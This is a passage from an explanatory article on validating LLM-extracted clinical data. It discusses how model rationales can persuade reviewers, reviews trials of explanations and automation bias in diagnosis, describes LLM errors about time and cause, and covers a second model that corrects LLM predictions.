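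A team can test for such habits without reading the rationales by editing the notes, for example changing the patient's age or deleting the quoted sentence, and running the LLM again. At $0.03 per note, rerunning all 2,087 notes would cost about $63. The LLM's answers were almost identical across five repeated runs at Maryland, so a different answer after an edit would probably be due to the edit. If deleting the quotation doesn't change the answer, the note may contain other evidence for it, and someone would have to read the note to find out.

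### Sixteen disputes, all settled for the LLM

A model's stated reasons can help a reviewer spot a mistake, but they can also persuade the reviewer to accept one. *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (Itoku, Theil and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to tell these effects apart. The team at Amazon was building an ontology, a map of how concepts relate to one another. Four annotators decided whether one concept was essential to another, for example whether verbal communication was essential to mentoring. They agreed unanimously on only 22% of 973 pairs and settled the rest in discussions that took about four minutes each.

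An LLM then classified a test set of about 320 pairs, and its answers differed from the settled ones on 16. The original annotators reviewed those 16 with the LLM's reasoning and judged the LLM correct every time. They took about a minute per pair, mostly to read, and reached agreement immediately.

Itoku and colleagues conclude that the LLM had found real oversights. They may be right, because the annotators' first answers were inconsistent and an LLM that applies the same definition to every pair could easily do better. If the annotators had been choosing at random, the chance of their agreeing with the LLM 16 times in a row would be about 1 in 65,000.

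But a persuasive argument would produce the same result. The annotators saw a detailed case for one answer and, as far as the paper describes, no equally detailed case for the other. Some disputes were also close calls. A pair counted as "required" only if the first concept was always necessary, and in seven of the 16 disputes the LLM had chosen the next category down, "usually necessary". No outside fact can show whether a skill is always or only usually necessary, so a fluent argument could sway the annotators either way.

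The rereading at Johns Hopkins is better evidence that the LLM was right, because a reviewer can find the name of a nursing home in the note. Reviewers also don't always defer to an LLM. In Borcard and colleagues' study of Charlson scores, raters who knew which score was GPT-5's agreed with it in only 17 of 51 disputed cases.

In a fairer test, an LLM would write the best case for each answer, and reviewers would see both without knowing which answer it had originally chosen. The team could also add some pairs on which the LLM and the annotators had agreed, and show reviewers a rationale for the opposite answer. If reviewers accepted many of those rationales, persuasion would be a serious problem.

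### Trials of wrong advice with and without reasons

Trials with planted or known errors can better separate the two effects. Jabbour and colleagues published one in JAMA in 2023, before LLM explanations were common. According to The Hospitalist, clinicians in 13 US states assessed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

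Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that accurate AI predictions with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not mitigate the harm. The explanations showed that the AI was relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, but clinicians did not use this information to catch the bias.

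A newer trial, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), tested reasoning written by an LLM. In it, 101 American radiologists diagnosed the same 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats, with any mistakes left uncorrected.

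Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. The ranges reflect whether GPT-4's explanation was right or wrong.

| Format of GPT-4's advice | Same diagnosis when GPT-4 was right | Same diagnosis when GPT-4 was wrong |
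|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91% to 94% | 30% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the LLM's errors. This is plausible in comparison with the list of five, but the table does not support it in comparison with the brief format, where radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often. The reasoning seems mainly to have made them more willing to accept correct diagnoses.

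Part of the 7.2-point gain also came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it answered briefly. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But the advantage was not significant when the team looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through faulty step-by-step reasoning, 94% of radiologists' answers still matched that diagnosis. This did no harm, and they may have recognised the diagnosis from the scan, but the result suggests that they weren't treating flawed reasoning as a warning.

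Better-written reasons can make wrong answers more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent LLM text worsens automation bias, but the review found no study that had tested this directly. Song and colleagues tested a similar question in *Radiology*, where ten readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions from GPT-5 or GPT-4o. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, higher-quality rationales increased the acceptance of wrong suggestions, with an odds ratio of 1.71. If readers would otherwise accept 30% of wrong suggestions, they would accept 42% at that odds ratio.

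In one case, the LLM mistook a benign-sounding tumour of the lung lining for a sarcoma. Its rationale scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The study did not randomise rationale quality, so the cases with good rationales for a wrong diagnosis may just have been harder.

These trials concern diagnosis, where the answer is not written in the record. When a feature value is factual, a rationale can direct the reviewer to the sentence that settles the question, an advantage none of the trials tested. The clinicians at Mount Sinai were more accurate with linked quotations than without the LLM, and they probably benefited more from the links than from any argument.

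### Errors about time and cause

Quotations often do not expose the errors that good LLMs still make. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested 11 models on seven medical tasks. Asking a model to reason step by step significantly reduced false or unsupported statements in 86.4% of the comparisons. Physicians audited the remaining hallucinations and traced 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about cause or time rather than gaps in medical knowledge.

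Those percentages are shares of the remaining errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than 97% accurate with step-by-step reasoning. If the same shares applied to its errors, about 2% of its answers would contain mistakes about cause or time.

A reviewer or a program can catch a false quotation by searching the note for it, but that search can miss a mistake about time because every quotation may be accurate. Three of the LLM's false positives at Maryland were patients for whom a clinician had recommended future rehabilitation or assisted living. The recommendation was in the note, but the feature covers the year *before* admission. A reviewer who checks only that the note mentions assisted living will accept the error.

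Mistakes about cause are even harder to catch, because they can depend on two passages that each look correct. Enalapril, a blood pressure drug, is a well-known cause of dry cough. *Clinical AI Cough Test Exposes Timeline Reasoning Failures* describes a test in which several LLMs attributed a patient's cough to enalapril even though it had begun before the patient started taking the drug, and some recommended stopping the drug. A reviewer could verify that the patient had a cough and took enalapril but still miss that the cough came first.

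The reasoning can even contain the correct fact. HLTH (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that "the cough began before she ever took the first dose" and then ignored it. A reader could catch that contradiction only by reading the whole rationale, not just the conclusion. This was a single invented case, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

Reviewers may also be least careful where such errors occur. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. It also finds that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

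A better feature definition can reduce this burden. A team can have the LLM extract the dates of the first dose and the first symptom, each with a quotation, instead of asking whether the drug caused the symptom. Software can then compare the dates. For long-term care, the LLM could extract the facility's name and the dates of the stay, and software could check whether those dates fall within the year before admission. The reviewer would only have to confirm written facts, though missing or approximate dates would still need judgement.

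### A second model that learns from outcomes

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (Bulgakov and Turchin, 2026) uses a second model instead of a person to process the reasoning. A small LLM first reads a patient's notes, writes out its reasoning and predicts whether an event will occur. A simple statistical model then receives the notes and the reasoning as weighted counts of words and word pairs. It is trained on past cases with known outcomes to estimate whether the LLM's prediction is wrong. If it classifies the prediction as wrong with enough confidence, software reverses the prediction.

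Suppose the LLM is right 70% of the time, and the second model keeps 80% of the right predictions and reverses 75% of the wrong ones. Accuracy after correction is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.75, or 78.5%.

Bulgakov and Turchin tried this on three tasks, and the table gives the best setting for each.

| Prediction | Share with the event | Precision, before and after | Recall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
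| Complaint leads to a payment | 21.5% | 31.1%, 31.1% | 39.1%, 39.1% |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 22.2% | 31.6%, 35.6% | 16.0%, 45.3% |
| Cardiac arrest in hospital | 2.3% | 3.7%, 4.4% | 42.5%, 42.5% |

The correction did not help with consumer complaints but helped considerably with readmissions. For cardiac arrest, it removed about 70 of some 440 false alarms, but the model still found only about 17 of 40 arrests, and more than 95% of the remaining alarms were false.

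The projected savings depend heavily on assuming that every intervention works. For cardiac arrest, Bulgakov and Turchin estimate that acting on the corrected predictions would cut costs by 23% if each intervention costs 2% as much as an arrest and always prevents it. By their formula, the saving would shrink to about 2% if interventions worked half the time. They also chose the best settings using the same test cases they report results on, which somewhat inflates those results.

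It is also unclear how much the LLM's reasoning contributed. The second model received the original notes as well, and the paper does not compare it with a model that used the notes alone. Ordinary word counts from the notes might have produced much of the gain.

The approach has an advantage over reading rationales because it doesn't require the reasoning to be faithful or even sensible. The second model can use phrases that tend to appear when the LLM is wrong, whether or not they describe how the LLM reached its answer. It also doesn't need experts to label cases when hospitals already record the outcome.

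Adapting it to feature values would require two changes. The second model would have to learn from values that experts had checked, not from the patients' outcomes. If it learned from outcomes, it could change a feature value because the patient later fell ill, and the feature's errors would then depend on the outcome it is supposed to predict.

The second model should also send doubtful values to an expert instead of reversing them. At Maryland, the LLM was right about 98% of the notes. Even a second model that caught every error would lower the accuracy if it also reversed more than about 2% of the correct answers. If it sent those answers to an expert, each mistake would take only 2.5 minutes of the expert's time. The second model's estimate could also serve as the uncertainty score in PAC labeling. Training the model would require many checked notes, though, because 1,017 notes at Maryland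 contained only 23 apparent errors.
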